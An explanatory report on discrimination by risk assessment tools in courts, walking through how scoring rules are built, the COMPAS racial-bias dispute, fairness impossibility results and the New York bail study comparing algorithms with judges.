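# Discrimination by AI tools in legal decisions: scarce data, proxy variables and their effects in courts and tribunals

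## How a decision tool learns from past cases

Courts, parole boards, police forces and employers use software to help them make decisions about people. Most of this software learns from past cases. A developer collects records of people and what later happened to them, a statistical procedure finds a rule that predicts those outcomes from the recorded facts, and officials apply the rule to new people. Such a tool discriminates when the rule, or the way officials use it, disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or origin without good reason. This can happen unintentionally. The records may include very few cases from a group, or a harmless-looking fact such as a postcode may correlate with a trait that the developer deliberately left out.

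Researchers have studied risk assessment tools far more than any other kind of tool, and most of that research is American. A risk assessment tool is a scoring rule that estimates the chance that a defendant will reoffend or miss court. The arithmetic is usually simple enough to do by hand, so these tools are a good place to start.

### From a case file to a "high risk" flag

Adam Cole, an invented defendant, is 22. Police have arrested him for theft, and a judge must decide whether to release him before trial. A court officer enters five recorded facts about him, called inputs, into a risk assessment tool. The tool adds 2 points for an age under 25, 2 for a missed court hearing in the past two years, and 1 each for an earlier conviction, an earlier jail sentence and another pending charge. Cole has one conviction and missed a hearing last year, so he gets 5 points out of 7.

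The points come from the training data, the past cases from which a tool learns its rule. For each past defendant the developer recorded the same five inputs and one outcome, the label. Here the label is a new arrest within two years of release. A fitting procedure then tried different weights for the inputs and kept the set that brought the predictions closest to the labels. In symbols, the tool computes

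raw score = a + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

where each x is an input, each w is the weight of that input, and a is a constant. Logistic regression, a common way of finding the weights, treats this sum as the logarithm of the odds of a new arrest. The probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(−raw score)). A raw score of 0 gives 50%, and a raw score of 0.85 gives 70%.

With many tools, court staff don't have to calculate exponentials. The developers convert the weights into whole points and look up how often past defendants with the same score had the outcome. *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (Desmarais and Lowder, 2019) describes this method for judges and lawyers. In Cole's case, 70% of the past defendants with 5 points or more had a new arrest. The court flags anyone above its threshold of 50%, so the judge sees "high risk" beside Cole's name, perhaps with the number, and then decides.

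That 70% describes people who resemble Cole on five inputs. The tool has no input for whether he started a job last month or told a friend that he plans to run. The maker of COMPAS, one of the best-known American tools, acknowledges in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) that its scales identify high-risk groups, "not a particular high-risk individual". The company expects staff to disagree with the score in about one case in ten.

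### Counting the errors

The developer tests the rule on cases that were not used to fit it. Suppose there are 200 such cases, each involving a person whom a court released and whose records cover the following two years.

| Points | Risk level | New arrest | No new arrest | Total | Share with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Low | 18 | 72 | 90 | 20% |
| 3–4 | Medium | 20 | 30 | 50 | 40% |
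| 5–7 | High | 42 | 18 | 60 | 70% |
| All | | 80 | 120 | 200 | 40% |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the recorded outcome. Here, 80 of 200 people had a new arrest, so the base rate is 40%. Of the 120 people who had no new arrest, 18 were flagged "high risk", a false positive rate of 15%. Of the 80 who had a new arrest, 38 were not flagged, a false negative rate of 47.5%.

The court could lower the threshold for a flag to 3 points. It would then miss only 18 of the 80 (22.5%), but it would wrongly flag 48 of the 120 (40%). Which threshold is better can't be determined from statistics alone, because it depends on how bad it is to jail someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who offends again. Desmarais and Lowder therefore call the labelling of a defendant as low, moderate or high risk "a policy decision, not a scientific one". The Bureau of Justice Assistance also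 points out, in *What Is Risk Assessment*, that an agency gains little from a cut-off that labels far more people high risk than it can supervise.

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor guide. The tool gets 144 of the 200 right, or 72%, but a tool that never flagged anybody would get 120 right, or 60%. The problem is worse with rarer outcomes. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) observe that where fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that always predicted "no" would be right more than 95% of the time.

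Validation studies therefore usually report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which measures how well a score ranks people regardless of the threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who had none, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 80 × 120 = 9,600 such pairs. In 5,724 of them the person with the new arrest is in a higher risk level, and in 2,652 both are in the same level, so the AUC is (5,724 + 2,652 / 2) / 9,600, or 0.73. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite values between 0.64 and 0.73 for six real pretrial tools, so Cole's invented tool ranks people about as well as the best of them.

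A tool can rank people well and still give wrong probabilities. If the developer added ten percentage points to every estimate, the AUC would not change. A tool is calibrated when people with the same score have the outcome as often as the score implies, and equally often whatever their group. Suppose the 60 people in the "high" row are 40 men and 20 women. If 28 of the men and 14 of the women had a new arrest, the rate is 70% for both sexes. If the numbers were 34 and 8, the row in the table would look the same, but the rate would be 85% for men and 40% for women. A judge who reads "70%" is relying on the tool being calibrated, but very few validation studies report calibration figures, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

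### Weighted sums and machine learning

Most AI tools used in criminal risk assessment are no more sophisticated than Cole's point sheet. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that most are actuarial, like those used in insurance. Researchers decide in advance what form the rule will take, typically a sum, and use past cases to set the weights.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a prominent American pretrial tool, for example, uses nine factors covering the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, the official description, sets out separate points for predicting a missed hearing, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. Seven of the nine factors count towards the new-arrest score, which runs from 1 to 6. The weights appear to come from a logistic regression whose results the developers rounded to whole numbers.

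COMPAS, a commercial tool and the subject of the most famous dispute over racial bias in this field, seems to work along similar lines. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* gives a formula for the tool's violence scale that multiplies each of five inputs by a weight and adds the results, but it leaves out the weights. Age and age at first arrest have minus signs, so higher ages lower the score. In the guide's example, a man of 51 with several arrests for violence, who was first arrested at 33, falls in the third of ten risk bands. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would fall in the eighth, which counts as high.

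"Weighted sum" fairly describes the general structure of COMPAS, but outsiders cannot confirm much more about its formula. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct COMPAS from outside and found that its scores do not seem to depend linearly on age, despite what the company had stated.

Machine learning, in the narrower sense that researchers contrast with actuarial scoring, also uses the data to choose the form of the rule. It searches through many possible forms, including rules in which an input matters only in combination with another, and keeps whichever predicts best. Youth might then raise the score only for people with a pending charge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one criminal risk tool of this kind in use, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. It is a random forest, which averages the results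 of many decision trees, each a branching series of simple questions about the inputs. It is unclear from the studies so far whether such methods predict crime better than sums do. One plausible reason they show no clear advantage is that a handful of inputs such as age and prior record contains few intricate patterns for a complex method to find.

Almost all tools that analyse images, sound or text use machine learning. Face recognition systems work from the pixels of a photograph, and hiring software may work from the full text of a CV. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word, as the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) explains to judges in England and Wales. Models of this kind have millions or billions of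 weights, and no single weight corresponds to a fact such as "missed a hearing".

This difference matters to anyone who wants to contest a result. Cole's lawyer can take the point sheet, redo the sum and show the judge that the missed hearing accounted for 2 points. A language model has no such sheet. But a simple rule can also be secret. One COMPAS pretrial scale has only eight inputs, and according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), the company published the inputs but gave the weights only to licensed users and "stakeholders".

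### Where bias can enter

Suresh and Guttag (2019) argue in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that harm can arise at any point between the first record and the final decision. They therefore object to blaming every unfair result on "biased data".

The training data may contain too few people from some group, or come from a different place. The COMPAS pretrial scale, for example, is based on 2,831 felony defendants from a single county in Michigan, and two counties in California later used it. An input may be a proxy, meaning it carries information about a protected trait that the tool is not given. The label may record something other than what the court cares about, such as an arrest when the question is whether someone committed a crime. The threshold may produce many more false positives for one group than for another. And a judge may read more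 into "high risk" than the number behind it supports.

The remedy depends on which of these is at work. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She adds photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a hiring model that was trained on people's ratings of candidates and rarely predicts that a woman is suitable. He adds data on many more women, but its predictions don't change, because the raters marked women down in the new data as well as the old.

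Lawyers instead distinguish between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A tool that added a point for being Black would discriminate directly. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact in American terms, occurs when a neutral-looking rule burdens a protected group more than others and lacks sufficient justification. If Cole's tool added a point for living in a certain district, and most people in that district were Black, a court would have to decide whether the point improves the prediction enough, and serves a good enough purpose, to justify the burden. Risk assessment tools generally leave race out, so the legal argument about them is largely about indirect discrimination.

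### Where the tools meet legal decisions

Judges see risk scores at bail hearings and at sentencing. Parole boards consult them before releasing a prisoner, and probation officers use them in court reports and to decide how closely to supervise someone. Police use face recognition to identify people in camera footage, and the match may later become part of a prosecution. Employers use software to rank applicants, and a rejected applicant may bring a claim before a court or an employment tribunal.

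Courts and tribunals have begun using language models for paperwork. Under the judiciary's guidance for England and Wales, judges may use them to summarise long texts if they check the summaries, but are advised against using public chatbots for legal analysis. In August 2025 Christopher McNall, a British tax tribunal judge, said that he had used AI to summarise the documents in a dispute about disclosure, and that he had satisfied himself that the summaries were accurate; Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* quotes the passage. Immigration judges have had training on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, which produces case outlines and summaries and can generate comments on whether a decision addresses the issues the parties raised. Barristers and AI experts quickly questioned its reliability, as Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration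 tribunals* reports. The Immigration and Asylum Chamber is also piloting a transcription tool that turns spoken evidence into structured case notes, according to the Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts*.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, of October 2026, allows AI to support judicial decisions but not to replace them. An AI summary can still influence a decision by what it leaves out. It is also much harder to test for bias than Cole's score, because there is no recorded outcome, such as a new arrest, to count its errors against.

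## COMPAS: the charge of racial bias and the defence of the score

In May 2016 journalists at ProPublica, an American news organisation, used court records from Broward County, Florida, to check how often COMPAS was right, and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS (now called Equivant), replied that its score was equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Three outside researchers reanalysed the data and agreed with Northpointe. Both sides used the same records and reported nearly the same figures, but they disagreed about which figures measure bias. Within months, other researchers had proved that no realistic score could meet both sides' standards for an unbiased score.

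### ProPublica's count

Judges in Broward County saw COMPAS scores mainly when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) describes how ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the 11,757 people with pretrial scores and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. In a random sample of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong. The main comparison covers the 7,214 people for whom the journalists believed they had two years of records.

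A person counted as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing did not count. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". ProPublica combined medium and high into one "higher risk" group because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones.

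| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among people who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely to have a low score. So the tool's mistakes tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones.

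*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which brought these figures to the public, compared two arrests for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, had taken a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when a woman ran after them. Her record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her an 8. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted tools worth $86. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. But a tool that is right about 65% of the time, as COMPAS was here, will make many bad mistakes about people of either race, so the case against it rests on the figures in the table and not on this pair.

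Larson and colleagues at ProPublica tested whether Black defendants in Broward received higher COMPAS scores because they were younger and had longer records. They used a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike in other recorded respects. After adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes, the current charge and even later arrests, they found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a higher-risk score.

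In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that, among defendants who had no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced this to 1.72. These factors account for much of the gap, but not all. The cause of the rest is unclear, because the regressions used only a few facts about each defendant, while COMPAS draws on a survey of more than 130 questions.

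### The defence: the same score means the same risk

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. The company did not deny that the error rates differed, but called the difference "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores are distributed differently. ProPublica quoted this passage in its reply.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp made the argument in more detail in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, but stressed that they were not endorsing COMPAS. They took their definition of bias from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, under which a test is biased if the same score goes with different outcomes in different groups. A higher average score in one group is not evidence of bias if that group also has the outcome more often. They applied this definition to 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's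 own files.

| COMPAS category | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |
| All | 39% | 52% |

Within each risk category, Black and white defendants had new arrests at fairly similar rates. The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants, so the score ranked people about equally well in both groups. Adding race to age, sex and COMPAS score did not significantly improve the prediction of a new arrest. In every category, Black defendants had new arrests somewhat more often than white defendants. By this standard, if COMPAS was unfair to either group, it was slightly too harsh on white defendants, which is the opposite of ProPublica's charge.

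Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed them for people under supervision after a conviction. This objection is serious, but it applies at least as much to Broward County, which was giving judges these scores for people awaiting trial.

A second complaint was that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. When Flores and colleagues counted only high scores as a flag, they found false positive rates of 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, compared with 42% and 22% under ProPublica's grouping. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 9, which favours COMPAS, but Black defendants without a new arrest go from being about twice as likely to be flagged as white ones to almost three times as likely. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* mentions only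 the second comparison.

Their criticism of one of ProPublica's secondary findings was stronger. The journalists had used a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance to infer that a high score meant something different for Black defendants. Such a result is weak evidence in a sample of more than 10,000 people.

ProPublica made a mistake in its technical response. The likelihood ratio, the factor by which a higher-risk score multiplies the odds of a new arrest, was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows the reverse, with 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. A higher score multiplies the odds by more for white defendants, but their odds were lower to begin with.

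### The same 805 people

ProPublica's better reply was that fairness looks different to the person who reads the score and the person who receives it. In its table, 805 Black defendants had a higher-risk score and no new arrest. They made up 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest and 37% of the 2,174 Black defendants with a higher-risk score. For white defendants, the corresponding figures were 23% and 41%. The first percentage is much worse for Black defendants and the second is slightly worse for white defendants, although both count the same wrongly flagged people.

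A judge considering a higher-risk score needs the second percentage, which gives the chance that the score is wrong. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the first, which gives the chance of wrongly receiving a higher-risk score. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a score might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective, "but from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". The two percentages are easy to confuse, and the same article does so when it describes the 45% as a share of Black defendants with higher-risk scores, which would make the tool look worse to a judge than it was.

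### An error in ProPublica's data

ProPublica built its two-year dataset incorrectly, and nobody in the dispute pointed this out for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, noticed the error by plotting the dates on which people received their scores. ProPublica's arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people scored before April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed people scored later who had no new arrest, but kept those who had one. The dataset therefore included 998 reoffenders who should have been removed, which raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2% to 45.1%.

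| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Higher-risk people with a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's central finding still holds after the correction. The false positive rate could not change, because it is calculated only from people without a new arrest, and the surplus reoffenders all had one. The false negative rate hardly changed, because their scores were similar to those of the other reoffenders.

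The correction weakens the defence more. Flores and colleagues used files with the same fault, so their rates of new arrest are too high. In the corrected data, a higher-risk score was wrong about half the time, and the difference between the races in the last row grows from 4 to 6 percentage points. But the defence's main argument depends only on the gap between the base rates, which is still there, at 13 points instead of 12.

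### Other groups and other tools

Flores and colleagues tested only for racial bias, but by their standard COMPAS did badly on sex. Larson and colleagues found that 61% of men with a high score were arrested again within two years, compared with 48% of women with a high score. A judge who read a high score the same way for both sexes would have overestimated the danger from women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward County did not use. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used ProPublica's data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else, and reported evidence of disparate impact on Hispanic defendants too. It raises the concern that tools developed mainly on white people may work less well for diverse minority groups.

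Studies of other tools had also produced evidence on both sides of the racial dispute. Larson and colleagues cite a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme, whom staff had assessed with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, another widely used instrument. The tool wrongly classified 42.7% of the African Americans as high risk, against 27.7% of the white men. They also cite a study of about 34,000 federal offenders, which found that Black people had higher average scores on the federal courts' own tool and concluded that bias was not the reason.

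The broadest later evidence concerns pretrial tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise a 2021 review of 11 studies in which the tools generally predicted about as well for one racial or ethnic group as for another, though three of the studies found lower accuracy for defendants of colour. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, this finding rests on whether people with the same prediction had the same outcomes. It therefore addresses only one side's test in the dispute, the one that defenders of COMPAS favour. Few validation studies report false positive and false negative rates by race, and those rates might have led the reviewers to a different conclusion.

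### Why no realistic score can pass both tests

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's finding follows from the defenders' whenever the groups' base rates differ. Within one group, let p be the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate, and PPV the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who are arrested again.

In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the tool flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags are a share PPV of all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people who have no new arrest gives

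FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the positive predictive value (PPV) is 0.6 and the false negative rate (FNR) is 0.35 in two groups of 1,200 people each. The base rate is 50% in one group and 40% in the other.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 600 | 480 |
| Correct flags (65% of them) | 390 | 312 |
| All flags (correct flags / 0.6) | 650 | 520 |
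| Wrong flags | 260 | 208 |
| People without a new arrest | 600 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in both, but the false positive rates still differ by 14 percentage points. The calculation does not use race, the tool's inputs or any detail of how the tool works. The first group has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people in it, and at the same reliability a larger number of flags are wrong. The group also has fewer people without a new arrest, so the wrong flags affect a larger share of them.

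A developer could equalise the false positive rates by flagging fewer people in the first group. If the flags for that group stayed as reliable as before, the tool would miss 57% of the group's reoffenders instead of 35%. Chouldechova calculates that the false negative rate for Black defendants in Broward would have to rise from 28% to around 70%.

The other option is to let the reliability of a flag (its PPV) differ between the groups, for example by setting a separate threshold for each. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best choice, since even a difference of five percentage points in PPV makes many more combinations of error rates possible. But two people with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, which could lead to a claim of direct discrimination.

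Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any threshold. They set three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group. People who have no new arrest must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people who do have one. Call the first average x and the second y, with scores expressed as probabilities. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

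p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, or equivalently p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x

If x is above zero, only one value of p satisfies this equation, so the two groups must have the same base rate. For example, if people without a new arrest have an average score of 30% in both groups, people with a new arrest must average 70% in a group with a base rate of 50%, but 55% in a group with a base rate of 40%. If x is zero, y must be 1, so the tool gives a score of 100% to everyone who is later arrested and 0% to everyone else.

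A score can therefore meet all three conditions only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and neither is true of Broward County. The same exceptions apply to Chouldechova's result, since her formula gives an FPR of zero for a tool that makes no mistakes, whatever the base rate. Even when base rates are equal, an informative score may not meet all three conditions, although giving everyone the same score would. A court cannot avoid the conflict by accepting "nearly equal", because Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result also covers human estimates of risk, so a judge who scored defendants by intuition would face the same conflict.

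*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this line of work by proving that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify that a model treats two groups fairly, since the groups can still differ in some way the list does not cover. It also finds that a model can be approximately fair while keeping some predictive power.

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* presented the new papers as the most far-reaching critique so far of such scores. Defenders of COMPAS read the same papers as confirming that the gap in error rates did not show a fault in the tool. The theorems support a narrower conclusion than either reading. They show that the gap alone is not enough to determine whether the developer did something wrong, but they don't show that the gap is harmless.

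### Which error matters more

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which condition to give up. Several researchers in the field, writing in The Washington Post (2016), called the disagreement "a subtle ethical question". By then the Wisconsin Supreme Court had mentioned the controversy while upholding the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

The argument for calibration starts from the judge's duty to treat like cases alike. If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk for one race and a 45% risk for another, a judge who knew this would have a reason to read the score differently depending on race. Equal false positive rates are also an odd target, because each group's rate depends on who else is in the group. If Broward's police had arrested another 1,000 Black residents over trivial matters, and all of them had received low scores and not been arrested again, the false positive rate for Black defendants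 would have dropped from 45% to 29% without any benefit to the 805 people who were wrongly flagged.

Calibration alone guarantees very little. A tool that looked only at race could use ProPublica's published figures to give every Black defendant a risk of 51% and every white defendant a risk of 39%. These probabilities would be correct on average for both groups, but a threshold of 50% would flag every Black defendant and no white ones. Calculating the AUC within each race would reveal the problem, because the tool gives everyone of the same race the same score. The defence of COMPAS therefore needs evidence of both calibration and AUC. Even a tool that passes both tests can place most of its wrong flags on one group.

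Chouldechova considers a simple rule under which flagged people get longer sentences. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between Black and white defendants is then the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, ProPublica's figures imply that Black defendants in this group would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants. Among people who would reoffend, the difference would be about 2.4 months. Chouldechova also applied two hypothetical rules to the Broward data, using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania. Under these rules, Black defendants received longer average sentences, whether or not they reoffended, for all but the most serious charges, where there were too few cases to tell.

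How much this matters depends on what the flag is used for. If a higher-risk score gets someone a place in a treatment programme, a false positive may do them good, and missing someone who needed the place is the worse mistake. If the score keeps someone in jail, a false positive deprives them of their liberty for nothing. Chouldechova cites estimates from criminal justice agencies that a false negative is between 2.6 and 15 or more times as bad as a false positive. Such a ratio justifies flagging many people who would not have reoffended, and it depends on a judgement about the value of their liberty.

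A court that uses a score for detention can hardly ignore the false positive rate, but that does not mean it must equalise the rate across races. Another option is to raise the threshold for everyone. In the reanalysis by Flores and colleagues, flagging only high scores removed the flag from about two thirds of the Black defendants and more than three quarters of the white defendants who had been wrongly flagged. However, the tool then missed 62% of Black reoffenders and 80% of white ones, up from 28% and 50%.

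### Are the base rates real?

All of these calculations take the recorded base rates as given. Flores and colleagues attribute the higher scores of Black defendants to "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism". But the records contain arrests, and it is difficult to establish whether arrests are a fair measure of offending. Chouldechova acknowledges that comparisons like hers may mislead if police catch offenders from one group more often than from another. The algebra would still hold in that case, but the base rates used in it would be wrong.

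Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this doubt to renew the critics' charge of racial bias. They reject the assumption that Black people offend at significantly higher rates, arguing that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested. They also apply causal methods, which try to separate the effect of race from the effects of factors merely correlated with it. They conclude that race causes higher COMPAS scores, and that models of this type add to the bias already in the data.

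The second conclusion needs some caution, because what they call the tool's training data are the Broward records that ProPublica published. The data Northpointe used to build COMPAS are not public, as Barenstein notes. Their analysis can therefore show what a model does with records like Broward's, but not how much bias Northpointe's model added to its own training data.

Their argument about the loss of accuracy from fairness constraints does not depend on that point. Critics of fairness constraints measure this loss against recorded arrests. If those records exaggerate the difference between Black and white offending, a model that fits them less closely might predict actual crime just as well, or better. Researchers cannot work out from the COMPAS data how much, if at all, the Broward records exaggerate it, because the data contain no measure of crime other than arrests.

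## The view that algorithms can be fairer than judges

ProPublica and its critics argued about whether COMPAS met a standard of fairness. Many of the economists and computer scientists who study bail think this argument leaves out the most important comparison, which is between the tool and judges. Without a risk score, a judge still has to guess what the defendant will do. If judges are more biased than the tool, dropping it makes decisions more biased.

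The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan describe American criminal justice as "inconsistent in its judgments, mistaken in its predictions, and disparate in its impacts". Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, point out that people in general are bad at reasoning about probabilities, and that the task stays hard even for experienced judges. Such faults therefore need not mean that judges are careless or prejudiced.

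Holders of this view also argue that an algorithm is easier to inspect and repair. Researchers can run it on thousands of old cases, count its errors for each race, and change one fact in a file to see whether the result changes. If they find a fault, the developer can change the rule. Nobody can test or correct a judge this way, and she may not know why she decided as she did. In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, Peluso Lopes (2025) sets out and disputes the argument that, because human judgement is biased and the human mind is inscrutable anyway, we might as well replace it with something more consistent.

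### How judges decide

There is plenty of evidence that judges are fallible. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in experiments with written cases, professional judges showed anchoring, where a number they had seen beforehand pulled their own figure towards it. The judges also showed out-group bias, the tendency to treat people from other groups less favourably than people from one's own. Studies of real court decisions also point to both biases.

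Some of the starkest evidence that judges are inconsistent comes from asylum cases. Researchers have found extreme differences between judges even where the court assigned cases at random. Over enough cases, random assignment gives every judge about the same mix of strong and weak claims, so a large gap in outcomes must come from the judges themselves. Judges also seem somewhat more likely to decide a case one way if they have just decided the previous one the other way, as if a run of similar cases were improbable.

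Judges also use less information than they think. They say they weigh many factors when setting bail, but a 1975 study found that they relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001), a two-factor rule, cruder than Adam Cole's point sheet, best described the bail decisions of about three quarters of the participants.

Some of the variation can arise because judges who agree on a defendant's risk have different thresholds for jailing him. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi accept that such differences are not necessarily irrational. These differences are still hard on the defendant, whose liberty depends on which judge is sitting that day. But to show that an algorithm would predict risk more accurately, researchers need evidence that judges get the risks wrong.

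### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence of this kind is a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had helped to prove that no realistic score can meet every standard of fairness. For the bail study, the team built their own prediction model and simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release.

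The researchers chose bail because the judge's task is unusually narrow. *Deterrence Effects*, a study of New York City's supervised release programme, explains that under New York law, judges setting bail may consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. A decision to jail someone should therefore reveal what the judge predicted. Where judges also pursue other aims, a researcher who treats every decision as a prediction will see mistakes where there are none. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

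The model consists of many decision trees, which the computer builds one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. Its training data covered only defendants whom judges had released, since only they could miss a hearing. For defendants kept in jail, the outcome the model is meant to predict does not exist, which is known as the selective-labels problem.

Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. A judge releases 60, and 12 of them (20%) miss court. The 40 she jailed might have missed court at a higher rate, because the judge, unlike the computer, saw the defendants and may have jailed those who seemed ready to leave town. If half of those 40 would have missed court, releasing all 100 would lead to 12 + 20 = 32 missed hearings. A simulation that applied the 20% rate to everyone would predict only 20, making the algorithm look much better than it is.

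New York assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges were far more lenient than others, which let the team get round much of this problem. To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose two judges each see 100 similar defendants.

| | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 80 | 16 |
| Strict judge | 60 | 11 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 20 whom the model rates riskiest | 60 | 8 |

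The strict judge jails 20 more people than the lenient one and prevents 5 missed hearings. Jailing 20 more people chosen by the model from those the lenient judge released prevents 8. The lenient judge released all 80 people, so every outcome in the last row is real and no one has to guess what a jailed person would have done.

This only works for making a lenient judge stricter. A model that took over all bail decisions would also release some people whom even the most lenient judges had jailed, and there is no data on how those people would have behaved if released. The researchers therefore ran several simulations with different assumptions about how much those judges had seen that was not in the records.

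### What the simulations found

New York's strict judges jailed people that lenient judges did not, and these extra people came from all levels of predicted risk, including the low ones. If the judges had differed only in how much risk they would tolerate, a strict judge would have jailed everyone a lenient judge jailed and then the next riskiest people. Among the riskiest defendants, a higher predicted risk made little difference to the chance of release.

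Many of the errors involved the current charge. Judges tended to release high-risk people whose latest charge was minor, and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The team also trained a model to imitate the judges instead of predicting missed hearings, and even that model did better than the judges. This is probably because it learned how judges usually decide a certain kind of case, and left out whatever made them decide differently on a particular day.

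In the simulations, letting the model choose whom to jail reduced crime, which here chiefly means failure to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, it reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The model could not achieve both reductions in full. It could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities, and the gains held up when the researchers allowed for the possibility that judges were giving weight to a defendant's job or marriage.

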